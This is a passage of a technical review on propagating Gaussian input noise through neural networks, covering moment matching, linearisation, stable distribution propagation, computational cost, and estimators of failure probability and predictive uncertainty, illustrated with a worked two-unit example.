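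After the activation, the method treats the layer's output as a Gaussian with the computed mean and covariance and moves on to the next layer. For a network with one hidden layer, such as the example, this gives the exact mean and variance of the output because the hidden units receive Gaussian inputs. However, the output distribution itself is not Gaussian. The example's margin can never fall below $-1$, the value it takes when both units are off, but a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance puts about 2.8% of its probability below $-1$. If the margin fed into another layer, that layer's formulas would use this inaccurate Gaussian as their input distribution.

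In a wide network, each unit sums many terms from the previous layer, and such sums are often close to Gaussian. Wright and colleagues consider this only a loose justification for the Gaussian approximation, and they list a theory of when the approximation is valid among the open questions. Cumulant propagation also tracks features of the distribution's shape, such as skewness.

### The covariance between two units

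The margin is the sum of the two hidden units minus 1, so its mean is $1.004 + 1.025 - 1 = 1.029$. Its variance depends on how the units vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \mathrm{Var}(z_1) + \mathrm{Var}(z_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2).$$

The variances contribute 0.675. The covariance requires a double integral over two correlated Gaussian variables, which researchers took much longer to handle than the single integrals above. Gast and Roth (2018) ignored the covariances and carried only each unit's mean and variance.

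Bibi and colleagues, also in 2018, gave a closed form for two ReLUs whose inputs both have mean zero. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \frac{\sigma_i \sigma_j}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the inputs. The hidden units of a trained network seldom receive inputs with mean exactly zero, and in the example both means are 1. Anqi Wu and colleagues (2019), who are not the Wu and colleagues that this report introduced earlier, approximated the covariance by starting from cases where it is easy, with means of zero or very large means.

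Wright and colleagues found a formula for arbitrary means and many activation functions. They take the Fourier transform of the double integral, in which the correlation appears only inside one exponential factor. Expanding that factor in powers of $\rho$ splits the double integral into products of single ones, and the result is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{\rho^k}{k!}\, d_{i,k}\, d_{j,k}.$$

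Here $d_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th derivative of the mean $\mathbb{E}[z_i]$ with respect to $\mu_i$, multiplied by $\sigma_i^k$. The series therefore needs only derivatives of the mean, for which the table above has formulas. For ReLU, the first derivative is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the probability that the unit is on, so the first term is the covariance of the two inputs multiplied by each unit's probability of being on. In the example, this is $0.25 \times 0.977 \times 0.921 = 0.2251$. The next three terms add 0.0007, 0.0005 and 0.0001, and the total of 0.2264 agrees with the exact value to four decimal places. The variance of the margin is then 1.128, compared with 1.25 from linearisation.

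Kuang and Lin accept that the infinite series is exact but classify the method as inexact in practice. Nobody can add up infinitely many terms, and they write that someone has to derive each coefficient by hand, so users must stop somewhere. The second half of this complaint is too strong. For $k > 1$, Wright and colleagues give a general expression for every ReLU term,

$$\sigma^k \frac{\partial^k \mathbb{E}[z]}{\partial \mu^k} = (-1)^k\, \sigma\, \mathrm{He}_{k-2}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) \phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

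where $\mathrm{He}_k$ is the $k$-th Hermite polynomial, which a simple recursion produces. They also have similar expressions for the step function and GELU, so a program can generate as many terms as it needs for these three. A new activation function would still require new algebra.

Truncation remains a limitation. Thompson and McCrory point out that the number of terms needed for a given precision depends on the covariances of the inputs. Four terms were plenty at a correlation of 0.71, but more are needed when two units receive almost the same input, because the powers of $\rho$ then shrink slowly.

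### Closed forms and residual layers

A closed form avoids the series. Thompson and McCrory, who work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, derive one for ReLU from known results on truncated Gaussian variables. Let $a_i = \mu_i/\sigma_i$, and let $\phi_2$ and $\Phi_2$ be the density and cumulative function of two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] ={}& (\mu_i\mu_j + \rho\sigma_i\sigma_j)\,\Phi_2(a_i, a_j; \rho) + \sigma_i\sigma_j(1-\rho^2)\,\phi_2(a_i, a_j; \rho) \\
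&+ \mu_j\sigma_i\,\phi(a_i)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_j - \rho a_i}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right) + \mu_i\sigma_j\,\phi(a_j)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_i - \rho a_j}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ gives the covariance. In the example, $\Phi_2$ is the probability that both units are on, about 0.913. The four terms add up to 1.256, the product of the means is 1.029, and the covariance is 0.226, as before.

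Thompson and McCrory checked the formula on a trained network with 12 hidden units that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells from two measurements. They compared the formula with sampling on 40 test cells, increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million. The differences in both the mean and the variance shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the formula is right and all of the error comes from the sampling.

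Kuang and Lin give an equivalent ReLU formula and describe closed forms for these covariances as new. For ReLU this is doubtful, since Thompson and McCrory's paper dates from January 2026, and Kuang and Lin themselves refer to a 1990 statistics paper by Bengt Muthén for another way to derive the formula. Their method covers more activation functions, however, including GELU and sine. For GELU, let $s_i = \sqrt{1+\sigma_i^2}$, $h_i = \mu_i/s_i$, $c = \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j)$ and $r = c/(s_i s_j)$. After some simplification, their result is

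$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] ={}& (\mu_i\mu_j + c)\,\Phi_2(h_i, h_j; r) + \frac{\sigma_i^2\sigma_j^2 + c^2\big(s_i^{-2} + s_j^{-2} - 1\big)}{s_i s_j}\,\phi_2(h_i, h_j; r) \\
&+ \frac{1}{s_i}\Big(\mu_j\sigma_i^2 + \frac{\mu_i c}{s_i^2}\Big)\phi(h_i)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h_j - r h_i}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right) \\
&+ \frac{1}{s_j}\Big(\mu_i\sigma_j^2 + \frac{\mu_j c}{s_j^2}\Big)\phi(h_j)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h_i - r h_j}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right).
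\end{aligned}$$

The derivation uses Stein's identity, $\mathbb{E}[(X - \mathbb{E}X)\, f(Y)] = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)\, \mathbb{E}[f'(Y)]$ for jointly Gaussian $X$ and $Y$, to reduce expectations of products to simpler expectations. The ReLU result then follows as a limit, because $\mathrm{GELU}(\lambda y)/\lambda$ approaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ as $\lambda$ grows.

Even a closed form must be evaluated numerically, since $\Phi_2$ has no elementary expression. Kuang and Lin compute $\Phi_2$ from a one-dimensional integral, which they approximate with ten points. In practice, both methods are therefore approximate for a single layer, but the closed form has a small numerical error without anyone having to choose a number of terms.

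The other extension is to residual layers, which add a direct connection around the activation:

$$g(x) = \sigma_{\mathrm{act}}(Ax + b) + Cx + d.$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the activation function. The two paths carry the same noise, so the output covariance includes the covariance between an activated unit and an input that bypasses the activation. Stein's identity gives this term. For ReLU, it is the covariance between the unit's value before activation and the bypassing input, multiplied by the probability that the unit is on.

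Suppose the example network also added $x_2$ directly to its margin. The second hidden unit depends on $x_2$, and the two have covariance $0.25 \times 0.921 = 0.230$. The variance of the new margin is $1.128 + 0.25 + 2 \times 0.230 = 1.838$, while a method that treated the two paths as independent would give 1.378. For a connection that skips several layers, Kuang and Lin carry the skipped values as extra entries in each layer, which makes the covariance matrix larger.

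The first step handles convolutions and average pooling directly because they are affine, but some other common components still don't fit. Wright and colleagues replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, with convolutions in their test network. A softmax at the end of the network is not a serious problem, because one can stop at the logits. But attention, the central operation of transformers, uses softmax inside the network, and Kuang and Lin describe moment matching through it as an open problem.

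The same layer-by-layer scheme works for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random too. If the weights and biases are independent of each other and of the inputs, Anqi Wu and colleagues' formula for the affine step, which Wright and colleagues adopt, uses the mean weights in place of $W$ and adds

$$\mathrm{Var}(b_i) + \sum_j \mathbb{E}[x_j^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(W_{ij})$$

to the variance of each unit. For instance, if the weight on $x_1$ in the first hidden unit had a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance going into that unit would rise from 0.25 to 0.2625. The product of a random weight and a random input is not Gaussian, which adds another source of error.

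### Stable distribution propagation

*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* makes a case for linearisation on different grounds. Its rule for a ReLU that receives mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$(\mu, \sigma) \mapsto \begin{cases} (\mu, \sigma) & \text{if } \mu \ge 0, \\ (0, 0) & \text{if } \mu < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $(0, 0)$ means that the output is exactly zero. A unit with a positive mean keeps its whole distribution, including the negative part that ReLU would remove, and a unit with a negative mean becomes a constant.

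The paper proves that no Gaussian is closer than this one to the true output of a single ReLU in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The true output has a point mass at zero and an ordinary Gaussian curve above zero. The unchanged input distribution matches the curve exactly, although no Gaussian with positive variance can reproduce the point mass. For the first hidden unit in the example, the unchanged input distribution is at a distance of 0.023 from the true output, which is the probability that the unit is off. The moment-matched Gaussian has the correct mean and variance but is slightly wrong everywhere, and its distance is about 0.030. When $\mu$ is negative, more than half of the probability is at zero, so the constant zero is the best choice.

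Moment matching and this method therefore optimise different things, and neither theorem shows which is better for a deep network. The total variation result is little help to someone who needs the variance. For example, a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an output variance of about 0.34, but the stable rule gives 1 when the mean is exactly zero and 0 when it is just below.

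For Gaussian inputs, applying the rule layer by layer gives the same covariance as linearising the whole network, $J\Sigma J^\top$, because the network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians. In the example, this again gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25. The mean is always the network's ordinary output, which the paper considers an advantage for networks that are already trained. Moment matching shifts the mean to 1.029 in the example, which is an improvement for anyone who wants the average margin under noise, because 1.029 is its true value.

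A more distinctive benefit is that the method doesn't need moments. A family of distributions is stable if adding independent members, or rescaling them, produces another member of the family. The Gaussian family is stable, and so is the Cauchy family, whose tails are so heavy that the mean and variance don't exist. Moment matching can't even start with Cauchy noise. The stable method instead carries a location and a scale $\gamma$, and for independent noise on the inputs the scale of an output is

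$$\gamma_{\text{out}} = \sum_i |J_i|\, \gamma_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the derivative of that output with respect to input $i$. If both inputs in the example had Cauchy noise of scale 0.5, the margin would have location 1 and scale $0.5 \times (2 + 1) = 1.5$.

### Time and memory

An ordinary pass through a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs takes about $n^2$ multiplications. Computing $W\Sigma W^\top$ takes two products of $n$-by-$n$ matrices, or about $2n^3$ multiplications with the standard method, as many as $2n$ ordinary passes. The activation step then requires a covariance for every pair of units. The number of pairs grows only as $n^2$, but the formula for each pair is fairly complicated.

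This computation is practical on small networks. Kuang and Lin timed GELU moment matching on two residual networks against 65,536 evenly spread samples. With five hidden layers of 400 units, moment matching took 88 milliseconds and sampling took 1.79 seconds. With 20 layers of 100 units, the times were 24 and 878 milliseconds. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, moment matching took about as long as 3,200 samples would on the first network and 1,800 on the second, so it is faster only when the user would otherwise need more samples than that.

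Kuang and Lin put linearisation in the same cubic class. This is true if one carries a full covariance matrix through every layer, which is usually unnecessary. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, so ten logits need ten passes and a single margin needs one. According to the stable-distribution paper, linearisation takes about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. In its timings on CIFAR-10, processing the dataset once with ResNet-18, a standard image network, took 9.85 seconds normally and 251 seconds with full output covariances. On a small three-layer network, the times were 6.29 and 20.8 seconds. The paper also estimates that one pass through its digit-recognition network using Anqi Wu's version of moment matching would take more computation than 12,500 ordinary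 passes.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its covariance matrix has about 22.7 billion entries. In 32-bit numbers, the matrix takes about 91 GB, or half that if the program stores each symmetric pair only once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and its full covariance matrix takes 38 MB.

A single standard deviation can describe independent noise at the input without such a matrix, but the first layer's outputs are correlated. If that layer has 64 channels at the full resolution, it has 3.2 million outputs, and a dense covariance matrix for them would take about 41 TB. With convolution filters of 3 by 3 pixels, most of these covariances are exactly zero, because outputs more than two pixels apart share no inputs. Each further convolution increases the distance over which outputs share inputs, and fully connected layers remove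 the zeros altogether.

### Keeping only part of the covariance

The cheapest remedy is the diagonal approximation, which stores a variance for each unit and sets every covariance to zero. The affine step then becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) = \sum_j W_{ij}^2\, \mathrm{Var}(x_j),$$

and a full propagation costs about as much as two ordinary passes. On the three-layer network, the measured overhead was under 1%. On ResNet-18, it was much larger, with times of around 30 seconds instead of 9.85.

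The approximation can be badly wrong in either direction. In the running example, the two hidden units tend to rise and fall together, and their sum varies more than the diagonal method allows for. In the altered network from the discussion of interval bounds, with margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.7$, the shared noise mostly cancels. The diagonal method can't distinguish the two cases and gives the same variance for both:

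| Method | Running example: mean | Running example: variance | Altered network: mean | Altered network: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching with covariance (exact here) | 1.029 | 1.128 | 0.721 | 0.222 |
| Linearisation | 1 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal moment matching | 1.029 | 0.675 | 0.721 | 0.675 |

The error can grow without limit as the number of units increases. Kuang and Lin give the example of a network that copies one input into $m$ hidden units and then averages them. The output equals the input, so it has the same variance, but the diagonal method treats the copies as independent and divides the variance by $m$. The stable-distribution paper reports a related problem in deep networks, where the computed spread can shrink from layer to layer because each layer discards the correlations again.

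A low-rank approximation $\Sigma \approx UU^\top$ keeps the most important correlations. The matrix $U$ has $n$ rows and only $r$ columns, and each column is a direction in which many values change together. For example, a change in brightness affects all the pixels of an image and needs just one column. Storing 100 directions for the 224-by-224 image takes 60 MB instead of 91 GB, and the affine step only has to multiply $W$ by each column.

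ReLU makes this harder, because the covariance after the activation generally doesn't have low rank. One option is to use only the first term of Wright and colleagues' series, which multiplies each row of $U$ by the probability that its unit is on, and correct the variances with a separate diagonal matrix. In the example, this gives a margin variance of 1.125 when both directions of the input noise are kept, compared with the exact value of 1.128. But the next affine layer generally turns the diagonal correction into a full matrix, so the program has to compress the covariance again and loses some of it each time.

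The approximation is also more accurate when a few common causes explain most of the variation in the noise. The usual test case is independent noise of equal size on every pixel. This noise has no dominant directions, so 100 columns would capture less than 0.1% of its total variance in a 224-by-224 colour image.

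## Reading robustness from the output's mean and covariance

An analyst can use the mean and covariance of the logits to estimate how often noise will make the network fail, which classes it will confuse, and how confident it should be. Unlike the results of attack testing, these estimates don't depend on the choice of attack or the length of the search, which supporters of analytic propagation claim as its main advantage. The estimates do rely on an assumed input distribution, and usually also on the assumption that the margin is Gaussian.

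### Two classes

The margin between two logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, where class 1 is correct, has mean and variance

$$\mu_m = \mu_1 - \mu_2, \qquad \sigma_m^2 = \Sigma_{11} + \Sigma_{22} - 2\Sigma_{12}.$$

If the margin is Gaussian, the failure probability is the probability of a value below zero,

$$P(m \le 0) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right).$$

The covariance $\Sigma_{12}$ can matter more than either variance. Suppose both logits have variance 1 and the correct one is higher by 1 on average. The formula gives a failure probability of 24% if the logits are independent, 1.3% if noise mostly moves them together (covariance 0.9), and 30% if it mostly moves them in opposite directions (covariance $-0.9$).

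Kuang and Lin reach the formula above by applying a step function to the difference between a rival's logit and the correct one. The output is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the failure probability. Moment matching through the step function gives this mean as $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$.

For the example network with a noise level of 0.5, the methods of the previous section give these estimates:

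| Method | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching with covariance | 1.029 | 1.062 | 0.166 |
| Linearisation | 1 | 1.118 | 0.186 |
| Moment matching without covariance | 1.029 | 0.822 | 0.105 |
| True values | 1.029 | 1.062 | 0.184 |

Moment matching gets the margin's mean and standard deviation exactly right, but its failure probability is about a tenth too low. The error comes entirely from treating the skewed margin as Gaussian. The true margin never falls below $-1$, and it falls between $-1$ and 0 in 18.4% of draws. The Gaussian puts 13.8% of its probability in that range and 2.8% below $-1$, for a total of 16.6%.

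If the threshold were $-1$ instead of zero, the Gaussian estimate would be too high rather than too low. Tracking the skewness would not necessarily help. The margin's skewness is about 0.25, and the standard first-order correction for it changes the estimate only from 0.166 to 0.167, because the correction is nearly zero one standard deviation from the mean.

Linearisation gets the mean and variance wrong, but its estimate of the failure probability is within 0.002 of the true value. Failure depends only on the sign of the margin, and the linearised margin has the wrong sign in fewer than 0.2% of draws. This accuracy is partly luck, because the most likely failures in this network occur where both hidden units are still on, so the slope at the nominal input is also correct at the boundary. If there were a kink between the two, that slope could be badly wrong at the boundary.

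Leaving out the covariance gives the worst estimate here, and the error grows as failures get rarer. At a noise level of 0.1, both hidden units are almost always on, and moment matching and linearisation both give about four failures in a million. Without the covariance, the variance is only 40% too low, but the estimated failure probability falls to about four in a billion, which is too low by a factor of a thousand.

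Errors can therefore arise in the moments and in the shape. Kuang and Lin measure these separately by comparing their result with the true output distribution and with a Gaussian that has the true mean and covariance. A method that matches this Gaussian exactly can still misestimate the tail of the true distribution.

### Several classes

With $C$ classes, the prediction is correct only if all $C-1$ margins $g_i = z_t - z_i$ are positive, where $t$ is the correct class and $i$ is any other class. Adding up the probabilities that each margin is negative counts some failures twice, since two margins can be negative in the same draw. Suppose two margins each have a 10% chance of being negative. These probabilities add up to 20%, but the chance that at least one margin is negative is 19% if the margins are independent, 17% if their correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they are always negative together.

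The margins are linear functions of the logits, so their means, variances and correlation matrix $R$ follow directly from the logits' mean and covariance. The failure probability is then

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - \Phi_{C-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[g_i]}{\mathrm{sd}(g_i)},\; i \ne t;\; R\right),$$

where $\Phi_{C-1}$ is the probability that $C-1$ correlated standard Gaussian variables all stay below the given values. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive this result for a linear classifier with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input. In that case each standardised margin is $g_i(x)/(\sigma\|\nabla g_i\|_2)$, and the correlation between two margins is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. (Their proof writes a union of events where it needs an intersection, but the formula is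 right.)

$\Phi_{C-1}$ has no closed form, and programs usually estimate it by sampling. These samples have only $C-1$ dimensions and never pass through the network. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, each sample has 9 dimensions, while an input image has 3,072.

### Estimators of average-case robustness

Han and colleagues define average-case robustness as the probability that noise leaves the prediction unchanged. If the network classifies the unperturbed input correctly, this equals one minus the failure probability. They recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging models, and adversarial robustness for security.

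They have two estimators for nonlinear networks. The Taylor estimator puts the margins and gradients at the nominal input into the formula above, so it is linearisation with a multi-class read-out. The MMSE (minimum mean-squared error) estimator instead uses averages of the margins and gradients over noisy copies of the input. This gives the linear approximation with the smallest average squared error over the noise distribution, whereas the Taylor approximation is accurate only close to the input.

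For two classes separated by a quadratic boundary, the paper bounds the Taylor estimator's error by a quantity that grows with the noise level and with the curvature relative to the gradient. The multi-class version can't be right as published, because it multiplies one such factor for each rival class. A single rival with a flat boundary would make the bound zero, however curved the other boundaries are.

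The experiments cover handwritten digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and use 10,000 random samples per image as the reference. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the MMSE estimator was the most accurate, followed closely by the Taylor estimator. Both were more accurate at low noise. The MMSE estimator stayed accurate up to higher noise levels on networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, as one would expect, since such networks are closer to linear.

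The example network reverses this order. Its average gradient under noise is about $(1.90, 0.92)$, so the MMSE estimator gives a failure probability of 0.165, further from the true 0.184 than the Taylor estimator's 0.186. The best linear fit over the whole distribution may not be the best at the boundary, which is the only place where the fit affects the failure probability.

Han and colleagues timed the estimators on 50 images. On a GPU, sampling took almost 20 minutes, the Taylor estimator took 2 seconds, and the MMSE estimator took 6 seconds with 5 noisy copies per image. These times imply speed-ups of about 600 and 200, although the paper's text gives only 35 and 17. The sampling baseline ran the network about 420 times a second, which looks slow for a ResNet-18 on such small images, so sampling in larger batches would probably narrow the gap.

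The paper also tests whether softmax confidence could replace these estimators. For the predicted class $t$, softmax can be written as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne t} e^{-g_i(x)}},$$

and the same function of the standardised margins is a fair approximation to $\Phi_{C-1}$. What softmax leaves out is the division by $\sigma\|\nabla g_i\|_2$, so it takes no account of how noisy the input is or how steeply the margin falls. In the example network it is 0.73 at every noise level, while the true probability of a correct answer goes from 0.999996 at a noise level of 0.1 to 0.816 at 0.5. On the CIFAR-10 network, too, softmax was the least accurate estimator.

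Han and colleagues also trained a small network to tell images with high estimated robustness from images with low estimated robustness, and it was right 92% of the time. The accuracy was 58% when the images were grouped by high and low softmax confidence instead. They conclude that their measure is better than softmax confidence at identifying images vulnerable to noise, but the result shows more directly that fragile images look different from robust ones. Images with low robustness tended to have neutral colours and an object that blended into the background, while those with high robustness had bright colours and strong contrast.

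Robustness also differed between classes. For instance, the network was much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes. A single average over the test set would not show these differences.

### From Gaussian logits to class probabilities

A failure probability depends only on the sign of each margin. Many applications instead require the probability of each class averaged over the noise, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{softmax}(z)]$ for Gaussian logits $z$. This integral has no closed form. A single exponential has mean $\mathbb{E}[e^{z}] = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, but softmax divides one exponential by a sum of them, and its mean can't be found by averaging the numerator and denominator separately.

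The ratio of the means can be badly wrong. In the example, the correct class's logit has mean 2.029 and variance 1.128, and the other logit is always 1. The ratio of the means gives the correct class a probability of 0.83, higher than the 0.73 without noise, because a few very large logits dominate the mean of the exponential.

With two classes, softmax is the logistic sigmoid $s$ of the margin, and a good approximation exists. It starts from the Gaussian cumulative function, for which the average is exact. Since $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that an independent standard Gaussian variable $Z$ is below $y$, its average over $y$ is the probability that $Z - y$ is negative. This difference has mean $-\mu$ and variance $1 + \sigma^2$, so

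$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The sigmoid looks much like $\Phi$ with a rescaled input. Matching the slopes at zero gives $s(y) \approx \Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\, y)$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[s(m)] \approx s\!\left(\frac{\mu_m}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\sigma_m^2}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \pi/8 \approx 0.393.$$

Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, fitted $\lambda$ to simulations instead. The fit produced the constant 0.368 in the previous section's table of activation functions and kept the relative error below 2% for variances up to 256.

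For the example network, the formula gives an average probability of 0.70 for the correct class, while the probability of a correct answer is 0.816. The two differ because a draw with a small positive margin counts fully as correct but contributes a softmax probability only slightly above 0.5 to the average. Multiplying the margin by ten brings the two numbers closer, since most draws then have a softmax probability near 0 or 1. The average probability rises to 0.83, while the softmax probability without noise rises to 0.99995. Averaging over noise removes much of the overconfidence that comes from large logits alone.

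For more classes, Daunizeau rewrites softmax as a function of the pairwise sigmoids $s(z_k - z_i)$ and replaces each of them with its average. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, apply this to neural networks. With the full covariance, the result is

$$p_k \approx \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne k} \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\mu_k - \mu_i}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda(\Sigma_{kk} + \Sigma_{ii} - 2\Sigma_{ki})}}\right)}.$$

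The values generally don't add up to 1, so we divide each by their sum. Lu and colleagues also use simpler versions that ignore the covariances, or all the variances except that of class $k$. This saves computation but loses the effect of shared noise. For the two logits above with a covariance of 0.9, the full formula gives the leading class 0.72, while the variance-only version gives it 0.68.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, change the network's output function instead. They apply $\Phi$ or the sigmoid to each logit separately and then divide by the sum. The mean of each numerator can then be computed exactly or very accurately. The only other approximation is replacing the mean of the ratio with the ratio of the means, which is exact when the sum doesn't vary. On synthetic logits, this method was more accurate than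 earlier closed-form approximations were for softmax. However, a network trained with softmax would generally need retraining for its new outputs to be meaningful, and the formula uses the logits' variances but not their covariances.

### Predictive entropy

Entropy condenses the class probabilities into one measure of uncertainty,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Applied to the averaged probabilities, it is called predictive entropy. In the example it is about 0.61, compared with 0.58 without noise and a maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

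Part of this entropy would remain even if we knew the exact noisy input, because softmax probabilities are rarely 0 or 1. The rest comes from the noise. Separating the two requires the average entropy over the draws, which depends on the whole distribution of the class probabilities. Mucsányi and colleagues approximate this distribution with a Dirichlet, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. They choose its parameters to match the approximate means and second moments of the class probabilities. The entropies then have closed forms.

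With two classes, the Dirichlet distribution reduces to a beta distribution. Matching it to the example gives parameters of about 3.5 and 1.5 and an average entropy of 0.52. The remaining 0.09 of the total entropy is caused by the noise. Lu, Mucsányi and their co-authors consider logits that vary because the weights are uncertain, so in their work the same formulas measure epistemic uncertainty instead of sensitivity to noise.

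### Predicting and designing harmful noise

In 2018, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem applied the output's moments to image classifiers in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*. Their formulas apply to a network with one ReLU layer, so they chose one ReLU layer in a deep network and linearised everything before and after it. The applications below use only the mean logits, which their method estimated more accurately than the variances.

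Bibi and colleagues began with AlexNet, an early network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single pattern that causes errors on many different images. They added a pattern from another network, VGG16, to each of the 50,000 validation images, assumed a little Gaussian noise on top, and used the formulas to compute the mean logits. They counted an image as fooled if the class with the highest mean logit differed from the network's original prediction. The predicted fooling rate was 38.62%, and the actual rate without the Gaussian noise was 38.70%.

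This agreement is less impressive than it looks because they linearised the network at the perturbed image itself and added only tiny noise, so the approximation could hardly fail. The overall rate can also hide errors on individual images. The class with the highest logit was right for 98.3% of the images, but the order of the top five was right for only 80.5%.

In their second experiment, they looked for the parts of an image where noise does the most harm. They restricted the noise to a 7-by-7-pixel window by setting all other entries of the input covariance to zero, and moved the window across handwritten digits one pixel at a time. At each position, they used the mean logits of LeNet, a small digit classifier, to compute how many images it would misclassify. The most sensitive positions were often those where extra ink would turn one digit into another, such as a 1 into a 7.

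However, the mean logits alone can make a network seem safer when it is more likely to fail. In the example network, raising the noise level from 0.5 to 1 raises the mean margin from 1.03 to 1.28, because ReLU cuts off the low values and keeps the high ones. But the true failure probability also rises, from 0.18 to about 0.31.

Finally, Bibi and colleagues designed noise to cause errors. For a target class $j$, they searched for a noise mean $\mu_x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that minimise

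$$\max_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}[z_i] - \mathbb{E}[z_j].$$

A negative value means that the target class has the highest mean logit. This search is practical because the moments are smooth functions of the noise parameters, so an optimiser can follow their gradients. For a ReLU unit that receives mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[z]}{\partial \mu} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[z]}{\partial \sigma} = \phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

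and the chain rule extends these to the whole network. The paper itself mentions differentiability only for the weights, as a way to train more robust networks, but the same formulas cover both uses. A count of failures among random samples has no useful gradient, because a small change in the noise usually leaves the count the same. Sampling can still provide gradients of the mean logits, with some random error.

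On LeNet, the method found noise that made the network classify an image of a 9 as a 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8, and samples from the noise confirmed the errors. The search could shift the mean of each pixel by up to 30 on a scale 255 wide, but the standard deviation could be at most 1.4. The errors therefore probably came mostly from a fixed perturbation, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, with a little random variation around it.

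They also changed just 4% of the pixels for LeNet and 2% for AlexNet, chosen at random, and caused errors on the handful of images they tried. For LeNet, the allowed shift was 550, more than twice the full range of pixel values, so some of these images could not come from a camera.

### Robustness curves without moments

Anyone who can run a network can also measure its response to noise directly. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a whole test set, in units of each input feature's own standard deviation, and compute the mean squared error. For classifiers, they use the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of errors, and their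 measure is the smallest $\theta$ for which

$$P(\text{error} \le \theta) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$. In other words, the test-set error stays below $\theta$ in 95% of the repetitions. This needs no gradients, formulas or assumption about the output's shape, but the network has to process the test set again for every repetition and noise level.

A robustness curve plots $\theta$, divided by the error without noise, against $\sigma$. Levene and Harris computed curves for five data sets, each with its own small network, and fitted each curve with an S-shaped Gompertz function. They used the curves to find how much noise a network tolerates before the error starts to rise steeply, at the knee of the curve, or before it doubles. They also ranked the data sets with a robustness index between 0 and 1, which compares the curves after rescaling them all to the same height.

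| Data set | Noise level at which the error doubles | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 0.987 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.663 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 | 0.404 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 0.276 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 | 0.171 |

The index and the doubling point almost contradict each other. The network for cancer deaths ranks first in the index, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's and, according to the fitted curve, reaches about 94 times its original value at $\sigma = 1$. The heart disease network ranks fourth, although its error never doubles. Rescaling the curves removes the size of the increase, so the index shows only how early or late a network's error rises relative to its own maximum. The doubling point is much more useful for judging whether a network tolerates a given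 sensor's noise.

Both measures average over a whole test set, so they can't show which inputs are fragile. Han and colleagues' estimators can, because they give a separate failure probability for each image.

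## Guaranteed bounds on output spread and failure probability

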